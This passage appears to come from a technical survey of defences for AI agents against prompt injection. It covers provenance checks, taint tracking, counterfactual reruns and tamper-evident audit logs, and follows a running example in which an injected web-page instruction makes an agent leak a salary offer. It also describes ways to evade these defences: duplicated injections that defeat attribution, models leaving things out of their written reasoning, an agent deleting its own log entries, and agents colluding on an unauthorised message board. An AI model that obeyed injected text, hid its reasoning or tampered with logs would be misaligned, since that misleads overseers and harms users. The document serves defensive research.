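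That number could be high. The call after a refusal is often an innocent attempt to do the task another way, and ARM would refuse it too. As published, the algorithm records this second refusal like the first, so it would apparently block the next call as well. ARM can also miss a leak if the agent makes a harmless call between the refusal and the email. Giving the agent the same uninformative message for every refusal would reduce what it can learn, but the agent would still know that its call was refused.

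### When the model rewords a value

All these systems trace a value more easily when the agent copies it exactly. If page 4 writes the outside address with "at" and "dot" in place of the symbols, the agent assembles an address that appears nowhere in its context, and a search for the exact text finds nothing. The systems handle this case differently.

| System | How it finds the origin of a reworded value | If the origin remains unclear |
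|---|---|---|
| PACT | Recognises some common transformations, then may ask a model | Gives authority-bearing arguments low trust |
| AuthGraph | Asks a model to examine the results of the permitted tools | Accepts the value unless the model can quote an instruction to use it |
| Agent-Sentry | Uses the agent's own report of the source, with text searches as a check | Often leaves the decision to its judge |
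| ProvenanceGuard | Asks a model whether the evidence implies the value | Refuses if the argument should have a source |
| ARM | Takes the list of inputs from the surrounding software | Has no method of its own |

PACT would probably refuse the assembled address, though it might also refuse an address the user had dictated in the same way. In a test on 20 real tools, PACT identified the correct origin 77.4% of the time. ProvenanceGuard handles legitimate rewording well in principle. For example, if a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, its model can accept $1,700 even though that number appears nowhere.

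AuthGraph's rule is lenient. Its published prompt tells the model to accept a value unless the model can quote a sentence from the permitted tools' results that orders the agent to use that value. Read literally, this would also let the false flight code through, because the instruction to use the code is in the hotel results, which the model doesn't see. But the AuthGraph paper reports that the system catches the code, so the prompt may not describe the whole procedure.

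An origin can also get lost when the agent saves the address from page 4 in a note and reads it back later. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) handles this with a rule that a value from an untrusted source remains untrusted when it reappears in the agent's history. Only independent support, such as the user giving the same address, can make the value acceptable.

### The leaked email, argument by argument

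The email in the running example has a recipient and a body but no attachment. The table adds one to show how PACT's rules would treat the same leak if the agent had attached the salary file.

| Argument | Origin | Role | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient: the outside address | Page 4, read during task B | Target | Refused, because web text may not choose a recipient |
| Attachment: the salary file | A file identifier from task C | Selector or target | Depends on the contract and on how far it trusts the file tool |
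| Body: the salary offer | A company file, read during task C | Content | Allowed |

The recipient alone is enough to stop the call. The body passes because PACT's roles concern trust, and the salary offer is a genuine company document. Deciding whether an outsider may read it requires the confidentiality labels used by information-flow control. PACT's contract could put the salary file on the forbidden list for email bodies. But a contract applies to the tool in every task, so this would also stop the agent from emailing the offer to the candidate when the user wants it to.

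If page 4 named a recipient that the user had already supplied for another task, the recipient would pass too. PACT would allow the email because every argument would have an acceptable origin.

### When three requests are open

None of the five evaluations had several user requests open at once. Each run contained one request or, in ARM's case, one constructed scenario, and Chinaei leaves concurrency to future work. Any claim about how these checks would handle the three tasks in the running example is therefore an inference from their designs.

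Suppose the user also asks the agent to email a receipt to the supplier as part of task A and the offer to the candidate as part of task C, and gives both addresses. The agent then reads an instruction on page 4 to send the offer to the supplier. The user supplied that address and asked the agent to email the offer, but never asked it to send the offer to the supplier.

Let $a_k$ be the value of argument $k$, and let $P_{i,k}$ be the values that request $i$ permits for it. A check that combines all open requests accepts the call if

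$$\forall k\ \exists i:\ a_k \in P_{i,k}$$

so each argument needs the support of some request. A sounder rule is

$$\exists i\ \forall k:\ a_k \in P_{i,k}$$

which requires one request to support all the arguments. With two recipients and two documents, the first rule allows four emails and the second allows only the two that the user wanted.

Even the second rule can accept a call because of the wrong request. Suppose page 4 tells the agent to pay the supplier again. Task A permits every argument of that payment, but the agent is working on task B, which permits no payment at all. The check should therefore use only the request for the active task $t$:

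$$\forall k:\ a_k \in P_{t,k}$$

The software around the model has to set $t$. If the model set it, an instruction on page 4 could lead the agent to label the payment as part of task A.

The existing systems would need changes to follow this rule. If AuthGraph received all three requests together, it would authorise the tools for every task, so a payment during the laptop comparison would pass the tool check and move on to the argument check. Similarly, if one open request asks for an email to Lily, Agent-Sentry's judge may treat it as permission for an injected email in another task. ProvenanceGuard compares alternative actions for the same step, which should keep it from treating the three requests as one ambiguous request, but it relies on the agent to identify which step it is doing.

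ARM has a different problem when tasks interleave. If it refuses a call in task B and the next call is the payment in task A, it links the refusal to the payment and blocks the payment too. If the tasks have separate contexts, ARM should instead link the refusal to later calls in the context that received the refusal message. In a shared context, the message is available to all three tasks, and the order of calls is very weak evidence of which task it influenced.

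Two other systems have features that would help. *ToolFence* (2026) counts a value from a tool as support for a sensitive argument only if the user explicitly asked the agent to get the value there. If the software gave its judge only the active task's request, an address from page 4 would have no support, because in that request the user asked for laptop information, not a recipient. *PACE* (2026) turns each request into a permission with limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and expiry, and text written by the model cannot create or widen this permission.

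If each task had a separate permission, page 4 could not trigger a payment under task A's permission, and limiting task A to one payment would stop the agent from paying twice. A request that combines tasks, such as adding the winning laptop to the candidate's offer, would need its own permission.

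## Inferring influence that leaves no copied text

The checks on arguments trace a value, such as an address, to the text it came from. They have nothing to trace if a source affects the agent's decision but supplies none of the text. Suppose page 4 had told the agent to send the salary offer to the supplier, whose address is in the company records. The agent would take the address from one company file and the body from another. None of the email's text would come from page 4, but the agent would not have sent it without that page. To find this kind of influence, a tracker has to estimate what the agent would have done without the source.

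Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to detect control influence as well as reworded content. It examines a run after it ends and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sinks.

### Matching reworded content

NeuroTaint's provenance graph has a node for each tool call, with the call's arguments, session and labels. A label names the source, the time the agent read it and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each edge also records the test that established it. For every sink call, NeuroTaint collects the sources whose labels reach that call and compares their text with the arguments, using up to four tests:

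1. **Marker.** During the run, NeuroTaint appends a unique random string to a tool's result. If the string turns up in a later call, the agent copied it from that result.
2. **Shared text.** NeuroTaint divides the length of the longest sequence the two texts share by the length of the shorter text. If 26 characters of a 40-character argument come from a web page, the score is 0.65. A score of 0.15 is enough for a match.
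3. **Similar meaning.** A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 0.60 counts as a match.
4. **Similar passages.** A hidden instruction may be one paragraph of a long page, and the rest of the page then dilutes the similarity. NeuroTaint therefore splits the page into short passages and compares each one separately.

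The third test can detect an instruction to forward all mail to an archive after the agent has reworded it as a suggestion to cc an archiving service.

When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels in the note's metadata, and writes the whole graph to disk at the end of the session. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report days later, in a different session. Retrieving the note restores its label but doesn't count as a finding, because the agent may not use the note. NeuroTaint runs its tests at the next sink call.

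### Asking whether the call would still happen

If no test finds matching content, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces one source with neutral text in the same format, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant. It then prompts a language model to compare both versions of the context and judge whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. If the judgment is no, NeuroTaint reports control influence. If there are several candidate sources, it replaces them one at a time and reports the one with the highest score.

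The published prompt has a judge model predict what the agent would do, without running the agent again. The score is the judge's self-reported confidence.

The order of the tests matters for the email to the supplier. By default, NeuroTaint treats web searches, emails and memory as sources, but not company files. The content tests would therefore find no match, and the counterfactual test could then identify page 4. But a user who also wants to trace secrets would add company files as sources, and the salary figures in the email would then match the offer. As the paper describes the procedure, NeuroTaint would stop there, without identifying the page that made the agent send the email. Running the counterfactual test on every source would fix this but take more computation.

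### What the TaintBench scores measure

Cai and colleagues created TaintBench to test NeuroTaint. TaintBench has 400 scenarios across 20 open-source agent toolkits, and in half of the scenarios an untrusted source is meant to influence a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, and each result is the majority verdict over five runs.

Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the system reports. F1 combines them:

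$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Reporting all 400 scenarios | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

The last row is simple arithmetic and still beats FIDES, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how well FIDES does its own job of enforcing rules while the agent works. FIDES refuses a call if untrusted text might have influenced it, so it will inevitably raise false alarms on a benchmark that tests whether the text actually did. NeuroTaint analyzes the run after it has finished and doesn't have to block anything.

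FIDES also reported nothing in four of the 20 toolkits, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a failed connection than poor detection. Without those toolkits, its F1 would be 0.578. NeuroTaint's large lead appears only on a benchmark by its own developers. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two earlier benchmarks by other researchers, but those label unsafe actions, not influence.

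The results for particular types of scenario are more informative than the totals.

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control influence | 40 | 37 found | 17 found |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 found | 5 found |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 found | 31 found |
| Source and sink present, no influence | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
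| Same topic, no influence | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every scenario where the source and the action merely shared a topic. This is a serious weakness in the laptop comparison, where all five web pages share a topic and similarity of meaning can't show which one the agent used. TaintBench contains few such scenarios. If half of its 200 scenarios without influence had been of this type, and NeuroTaint had raised a false alarm in all of them, its precision would have been about 0.65.

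The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If this refers to the scenarios without influence, the stricter threshold made false alarms less likely, but real users couldn't reserve it for such runs because they don't know in advance which runs are without influence.

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. The drop is probably due more to TaintBench's labels than to a weakness in NeuroTaint. TaintBench labels a scenario by what its designers intended, so if a stronger model ignores the malicious text, there is no influence to find, but the benchmark still counts a miss.

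NeuroTaint is cheap. The audit adds 0.25 seconds per execution unit on average, and each counterfactual question uses 457 tokens.

### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a judge, which reads a finished transcript, can't distinguish a cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to the moment before the action, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue.

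Some evidence suggests that judges do badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best judges identified the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that made a task fail. The question in NeuroTaint is easier because the source is given and the answer is only yes or no.

AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, does run the agent again, and does so before each tool call. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ as

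$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is what that probability would be if the tool results still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent. A large difference means the tool results drove the decision. These probabilities are not available from commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the agent once more and checks whether the call reappears.

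For the second run, AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged so that small random differences don't accumulate. A language model rewrites the tool results, turning structured data into prose and orders into neutral statements. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send it. If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If it calls the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call serves the user's request. If it doesn't call the tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

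The rewriting has an advantage over deleting a source because it keeps the facts. If a tracker deleted page 4, the laptop report would lose the page's information about laptops and change as a result, even if the hidden instruction had no effect on it.

He et al. tested AttriGuard against four standard attacks on AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate fell from 16.9% to zero, and the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate fell from 15.5% to zero, but task completion also fell, from 59.8% to 54.4%. Each task took about three times as long. When attackers knew how AttriGuard worked and could try 200 variations, they succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. Similar attacks on the other defences had success rates of 25% to 82%.

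AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together, so its verdict is a coarse provenance record. It can establish that something the agent read caused the tool call, but not which result did.

A tracker can also identify an influence correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases around actions such as transferring money to Alice. Her account number comes from the user in one version and from a legitimate banking tool in the other. They scored both versions with a method modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes one source at a time and uses a separate model to estimate how much support the action loses.

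When the number came from the tool, the score moved toward "attack" in all 24 cases. With Llama as the scoring model, the average shift was 1.18, compared with 0.53 when an unauthorised recipient replaced Alice. The first shift is correct for provenance tracking, because the tool did supply the number, but it becomes an error when a guard treats influence as evidence of wrongdoing.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on constructed cases, where it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, with no reliable difference between the two. It did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, where unauthorised outcomes fell from 24.3% to 2.9%.

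### The cost of testing every source

In the running example, removing each of the 12 texts once for each of the 4 actions takes 48 reruns. If the agent always behaved the same way in the same context, these reruns would identify every cause that acts alone. Of the 48 possible links, only the 13 true ones would remain: 3 for the payment, 5 for the report, 3 for the draft and 2 for the email.

Real agents behave somewhat randomly. The wording of the laptop report would change in every rerun, so the tracker needs a way to ignore unimportant differences, as AttriGuard does with its judge. The agent might also send the email in one run and not in the next. Suppose it sends the email in 60% of runs with a certain text in its context and 40% without it. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires nearly 100 runs of each version. Running the agent 100 times on each of the 48 altered and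 4 unaltered contexts would take 5,200 runs. If removing page 4 takes the email from almost certain to almost impossible, a handful of runs of each version is enough. Asking NeuroTaint's judge the same 48 questions would use only about 22,000 tokens, but its answers would be predictions rather than results from actual runs.

Testing by task first reduces the number of reruns from 48 to 32. The tracker starts by removing all of one task's texts at a time, which takes 3 reruns per action, or 12 in total. It then tests individual texts only from tasks whose removal changed the action. That takes another 20 reruns: 4 for the payment, 5 for the report, 3 for the draft and 8 for the email, which depends on both B and C.

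These counts assume that each rerun is a single model call, with the earlier history held fixed. If page 4 had first led the agent to open another file, the rerun would have to start before that step and call the tools again. Resending emails and payments for a test is unsafe, so Shah uses simulated tools and leaves out real side effects.

A past state is also hard to restore completely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. A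 tracker should therefore first rerun the agent with nothing changed and check that it reproduces the original run.

### Causes that hide one another

Removing one source at a time can miss causes even with a perfect rerun. Suppose pages 2 and 4 both contain the instruction to send the salary offer. The table compares an agent that obeys if it sees either page with one that obeys only if it sees both.

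| Pages in the context | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Sent | Sent |
| 4 only | Sent | Not sent |
| 2 only | Sent | Not sent |
| Neither | Not sent | Not sent |

If either page alone is enough to make the agent send the email, removing one changes nothing, so the test identifies no cause. If the agent needs both pages, removing either one stops the email, so each page looks fully responsible.

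An attacker can easily create the first situation by publishing the same instruction on two pages. NeuroTaint would miss both, because for each page the judge would correctly answer that the agent would have sent the email without it. AttriGuard avoids the problem because it weakens all the tool results at once. Removing the texts one task at a time also partly works, since the email disappears when all five web pages are removed, but the tracker still can't tell which page was responsible. Testing every pair of the 12 texts would take 66 reruns per action and would still fail if the attacker published a third copy. Testing larger combinations as well quickly becomes impractical, because 12 texts have 4,096 possible combinations.

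The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the effect of adding a source over every order in which the sources could be added. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the email when the context contains only the pages in $S$. For page 4,

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{4\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{2,4\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

If either page is enough, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If the agent needs both, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. The method finds both pages in both cases, but the scores are identical. To learn whether blocking page 4 alone would have prevented the leak, an investigator has to look at the reruns.

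Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, estimates each step's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for a run's outcome. It repeatedly keeps some of the agent's decisions fixed and lets the agent make the others again. In an artificial model where a failure required two steps, the system gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45. These add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested it only on artificial models, where the true causes are known, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

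Redoing a step also redoes every random choice after it, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter. For single steps, Shah's rule is to blame the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. For the leaked email, that would be the model call that requested the email, which is the right step but still has 12 texts in its context. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly has a language model propose several corrections to a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failed run into a success. This shows where a repair would work, but not necessarily where the problem began.

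Removing a source can also fail to reveal its influence when the agent's own text carries that influence. For example, if the agent reads page 4 and writes that it must now send the offer, that plan remains in the context when the tracker removes the page. The agent may then send the email anyway, making it appear that page 4 had no influence. AttriGuard's second run seems to have this problem because it keeps the agent's earlier outputs word for word. To prevent it, the tracker has to use the provenance graph to find everything the agent derived from the source, and remove that text along with the source.

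### Measuring influence inside the model

If a developer runs the model on their own computers, they can measure how information moves through it. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from earlier tokens, with a weight for each. *Isotope*, an open-source project, uses these weights to track sources. Each token $t$ starts with a share of 1 for the source it came from, and every layer $l$ mixes the shares:

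$$U_{l+1}(t) = (1 - \alpha)\, U_l(t) + \alpha \sum_j W_l(t,j)\, U_l(j)$$

Here $U_l(t)$ is the list of shares for each source, $W_l(t,j)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, and $\alpha$ is the measured contribution of attention to the token's new state. At the token that selects the tool, Isotope compares the untrusted share with the user's:

$$u = \frac{U_{\text{untrusted}}}{U_{\text{untrusted}} + U_{\text{user}}}$$

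If $u$ is too high, it withholds the call. One measurement gives a figure for each of the 12 texts, without reruns. Two pages with the same instruction would probably each get a share, so neither would completely hide the other.

The project tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with 16 tasks containing injections and 10 harmless ones. Attack success fell from 44% to zero, and the agent completed 9 of the 10 harmless tasks. It completed only 2 of them under a stricter rule that blocked every dangerous action once untrusted text was in the context. The average untrusted share was 0.65 for the attacker's actions and 0.07 for harmless ones. But the body of harmless emails scored 0.55 to 0.60, because the user had asked the agent to quote a document. Isotope therefore checks the choice of tool and arguments such as the recipient, but not the body.

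The developers wrote all 26 tasks and used 7 of them to set the thresholds, so the test was easy. The numbers also depend heavily on the calculation. A well-known earlier version of the formula, which sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and averages the attention weights evenly, assigned almost no influence to injections that had plainly worked. When Isotope's developers measured $\alpha$, its median was 0.19. Even a well-calibrated share only estimates how much information reached the decision. Finding out whether the agent would have decided differently without the source still takes a rerun.

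Isotope added 8.4% to the model's running time on the computer used for the test. The slowdown would be greater on hardware that relies on faster attention methods, because these never store the attention weights that Isotope needs. Agents that use a commercial model over the internet can't use Isotope.

### The model's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning may report what influenced it, as in "the page says I must send the offer to the supplier". These self-reports take no extra work to collect, but He and colleagues do not rely on them because a model taken over by an injection can invent a legitimate-sounding reason for what it does.

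The reasoning may also be incomplete when there is no attack. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

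The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizing research findings (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), reports that newer models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing down any working, and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. The second finding comes from tests with explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But both findings make it risky to infer anything from what the reasoning omits, because a model that can solve a hard problem without writing down its working can also act on a page it has read without mentioning it.

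Written reasoning still helps an investigator decide what to test first. If it mentions page 4, the investigator can start by removing that page, and may find the email's trigger with one set of reruns instead of up to 12. If it mentions none of the texts, all 12 remain candidates.

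## Investigating an incident and auditing data flows

Suppose nothing stopped the leaked email, and the next morning an employee notices the outside address in the mail server's delivery log. The agent worked on all three tasks in one context, and its software kept a full record of every call. An investigator has to find out what caused the email, what else the same cause affected, and what the company can still fix.

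*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, describes the two basic procedures. Backward tracing follows the provenance graph from a suspicious event to its causes, and forward tracing follows it from a cause to its effects. In both, the order of events limits which paths count. If influence passes along the edges $e_1, \ldots, e_k$, and $t(e)$ is the time of each transfer, then

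$$t(e_1) \leq t(e_2) \leq \cdots \leq t(e_k)$$

For example, a file that the agent finished writing before it opened page 4 can't contain anything from page 4. This rule removes nothing in the running example, because the agent did all 12 reads before any of the 4 actions.

### Tracing the email back to its causes

The agent has to stop first, because the instruction on page 4 is still in its context and the next model call could obey it again. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. Cancelling has to include scheduled scripts, which would otherwise run without the agent. The investigator also turns off any automatic deletion of logs, then works backwards:

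1. Confirm the email. The agent's log and the mail server's log agree on the recipient and the time, so the email really left the company.
2. Find the model call that requested it. The record of that call lists 12 texts, all of them possible causes.
3. Search the texts for the email's arguments. The outside address appears only on page 4, and the figures in the body appear only in the salary offer.
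4. Test whether page 4 also made the agent send the email. The investigator repeats the model call several times without page 4, using simulated tools, and the agent sends nothing. If it had still sent the email, the next step would be to search the other pages for a copy of the instruction.
5. Find out how each cause entered the context. Task B opened page 4 to compare laptops, and task C opened the salary offer to draft the reply. The user's requests justify both reads, so the trail ends at the unknown author of page 4.

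Two of the 12 possible links remain, and the text search made most of the reruns unnecessary.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* sorts an agent's actions into four groups: those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those the agent started by itself, and those whose origin can't be determined. The leaked email fits none of these groups because a stranger's instruction caused it. The investigator therefore has to record whose instruction the agent followed and how freely the agent interpreted it.

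A person can examine sixteen tool calls by hand, but some incidents involve far more. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes the developer Brian Kuan on a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Reading them at one a minute would take twelve days without a break, and Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. *Minos* (2026) uses several AI agents to trace backward through the graph, one of which decides what to look up next. If such a system also read the texts stored from an agent's run, the instruction on page 4 could mislead it too.

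### Tracing page 4 forward to its effects

All four actions had page 4 in their context, so forward tracing starts with four possible effects. The backward trace has already confirmed that page 4 affected the email. When the investigator reruns the other three actions without page 4, the payment and the draft stay the same, but the laptop report changes because it used the page's information about laptops.

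The investigator also has to check anything the agent saved. Suppose the agent had stored its laptop recommendation as a memory note and used the note in a purchase request the next morning. Page 4 would not have been in that request's context, so a search of contexts alone would miss the connection, but the note's list of sources would show it. The investigator has to check files, sub-agents' results and scheduled jobs in the same way, and use kernel-level records for whatever happened outside the tool log.

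Messages between agents can make this much harder. Goli cites an investigation into the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Unless a log records which agents read a message, an investigator can't trace the message's effects beyond the board.

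### Deciding what to stop and undo

| Item | Connection to page 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment (A) | In context, but no effect in reruns | Leave it in place |
| Laptop report (B) | Page 4 supplied some of its content | Withdraw it, suspend task B and redo the comparison without page 4 |
| Draft reply (C) | In context, but no effect in reruns | Keep it, and continue task C in a new context |
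| Email | Page 4 supplied the instruction and the address | Ask the recipient to delete it and tell the candidate |

Without the reruns, a cautious company might have tried to reverse the payment and discarded the draft, adding to the damage. Task A has no work left. Task C's draft is sound, but the task needs a new context because the old one still contains page 4.

Some effects are permanent. The recipient has seen the salary offer and may have copied it, and a request to delete the email can't change that. A company can replace a leaked password, but it has no similar fix for a leaked salary. The attacker may also have learned that the instruction works and could put it on other pages. A wrong payment is easier to deal with, since a refund could compensate for it.

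Little research covers this stage. Wang and colleagues listed 25 benchmark entries relevant to agent provenance, and none measures whether provenance helps an agent repair damage, for example by removing a bad memory or reversing a change.

### Auditing one file

An audit can also start from a data item, even if nobody suspects an incident. An auditor who wants to know what happened to the salary offer would look up its hash and ask the following questions.

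| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which task opened the file? | C | Agent's call log |
| Which of the calls behind the four actions had it in context? | All 4, across A, B and C | List of texts in each context |
| Which outputs contain information from it? | The draft reply and the email | Text comparison |
| Who received those outputs? | Nobody has received the draft. The email went to the outside address | Mail server's log |
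| Who else has a copy? | The model's provider, if another company runs the model, and the company's log store | Model traffic and storage records |

The first two answers differ because the tasks shared a context. The software sent the salary offer to the model again when the agent paid the supplier and when it wrote the laptop report. A search only for calls that opened the file would therefore miss tasks A and B.

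The second answer also limits how much the auditor has to check. A text comparison can miss reworded content, such as a comment in the laptop report that the new employee is expensive. But unless the information also passed through a note or another saved text, it can only appear in the four outputs written with the file in context, and the auditor can read all four.

### What each record can settle

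| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's call log | The active task, the arguments and the texts in context | Which text caused the call |
| Permission log | Who or what allowed the call, and under which rule | Whether the person who approved it understood it |
| Mail server's log | Whether an email left, when and to whom | Which task or text led to it |
| Kernel's record | Which files a script opened and where it connected | Why the agent wrote the script |
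| Text comparison | Which source contains the same words or figures | Whether that source influenced the decision to act |
| Rerun | Whether the agent acts without a given text | A cause that another text can replace |
| Model's written reasoning | The reason the model gave | Whether that was the real reason |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of how these records work together. A firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must be in a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and comes from a separate authorisation server. An auditor compares the logs written by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

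For the first email, all three logs agree. For the second, the agent's log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in the chat, but the authorisation server has no grant, so the email broke the rule. For the third, the agent's log lacks the identifier linking it to the other logs, and the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can determine whether that email complied.

An auditor can refute the claim that every email had approval by proving one violation. In this case the violation is a missing grant, so the auditor has to know that the server's log is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every email and that each one had approval.

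The same applies to a claim that the salary offer never left the company. The leaked email disproves it. If there had been no such email, the auditor would need complete records of every way data could leave the company, including web requests and scripts, before accepting the claim.

### Protecting the records from changes

These conclusions are only as reliable as the logs. If the agent has a shell and can write to its own log, it could also follow an instruction on page 4 to delete the entry for the email. The software should therefore send each entry to storage that the agent can't change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves both the permission checks and the log to a separate system, so the program running the agent has no signing keys or policies to tamper with.

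The company's own administrators could still edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint $h_i$, which the software computes from the record and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $\parallel$ means joining the two pieces of text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a fingerprint before the first record. The example below covers three of the agent's calls, with invented two-character fingerprints. (Real ones are much longer.)

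| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task B opened page 4 | GENESIS | 3f |
| 2 | Task C opened the salary offer | 3f | a9 |
| 3 | Task B sent an email | a9 | 71 |

Suppose an administrator changes record 2 to "Task C opened the interview notes". The new text produces a different fingerprint, say c4, which doesn't match the stored a9. Replacing a9 with c4 breaks the link to record 3. If the administrator recalculates record 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 5e instead of 71. Only someone who kept a copy of 71 can detect the change.

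Deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain of two records, so an outsider has to keep the number of records as well as the last fingerprint. Even then, matching fingerprints don't prove that the original entries were true, because they would also match if the software had recorded "interview notes" from the start.

Other protections cover different weaknesses.

| Protection | What it proves | What it leaves open |
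|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this record | A false record signed with the right key |
| Trusted timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Whether it is true or complete |
| Attestation | Which program was running when it made the record | False information supplied to that program |
| Independent second log | Where the two accounts differ | Events missing from both |

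Attestation is a signed statement about software, such as a chip's report of which program a computer loaded. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines signatures, timestamps and a Merkle log, which arranges fingerprints (hashes) of the records in a tree. An auditor can then check that a record belongs to a log of a million by examining about 20 fingerprints, without seeing the other records.

A second log is the best way to find omissions and inventions in an agent's record. *Hearsay* (2026) records all traffic between the agent's software and the model, using a process that the agent's software doesn't control, and compares this log with the agent's own. Anything missing from the agent's log is an omission, and anything that appears only there is an invention or a rewrite. The comparison follows fixed rules because giving examiners the second log did not improve their answers. Most of what they cited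 from it was the agent's own words, and the log proves only that the agent wrote them.

Wang and colleagues reviewed agent provenance systems and found none whose description established that its traces were tamper-evident or attested. A trace without such protection is good enough for debugging, but an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds it. They also note that attestation can protect a provenance graph from changes without making its inferred edges correct. For example, if an investigator wrongly concludes that page 2 caused the email, signing that conclusion doesn't correct it.

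Tools with some of these protections now exist. Kuan's halo-record, the open-source package that Zorz describes, adds a hash-chained log to an agent with one line of Python. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. The package runs inside the agent, so a compromised agent could probably give it false entries. The company that runs the agent could also delete an entry and rebuild the chain. To detect this, an outside witness has to regularly store the number of records and the latest fingerprint.

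### Limiting what the records reveal

A full log of the running example contains another copy of the salary offer, and that copy may be easier to steal than the original. If the software saves the complete input of each model call, the calls behind the four actions add four copies, and the draft and the email may add more. The main ways to reduce this risk each make an investigation harder in a different way.

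| Method | Benefit | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | The removed data never enters the log | Nobody can compare the removed text or rerun the agent with it |
| References in place of content | Most investigators can work without seeing the content | A protected store must still hold the texts |
| Access rules | Fewer people can read the log | Investigators may have to wait for permission |
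| Short retention | Old data can't leak | The evidence may be gone when someone discovers the incident |

Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of each value, and finds the secrets to redact by matching common formats. This should work for a credit card number, but it could easily miss a sentence about someone's salary. The hash of a short value is also weak protection. If the log contains the hash of an annual salary, anyone can hash every whole number from 50,000 to 150,000 and look for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

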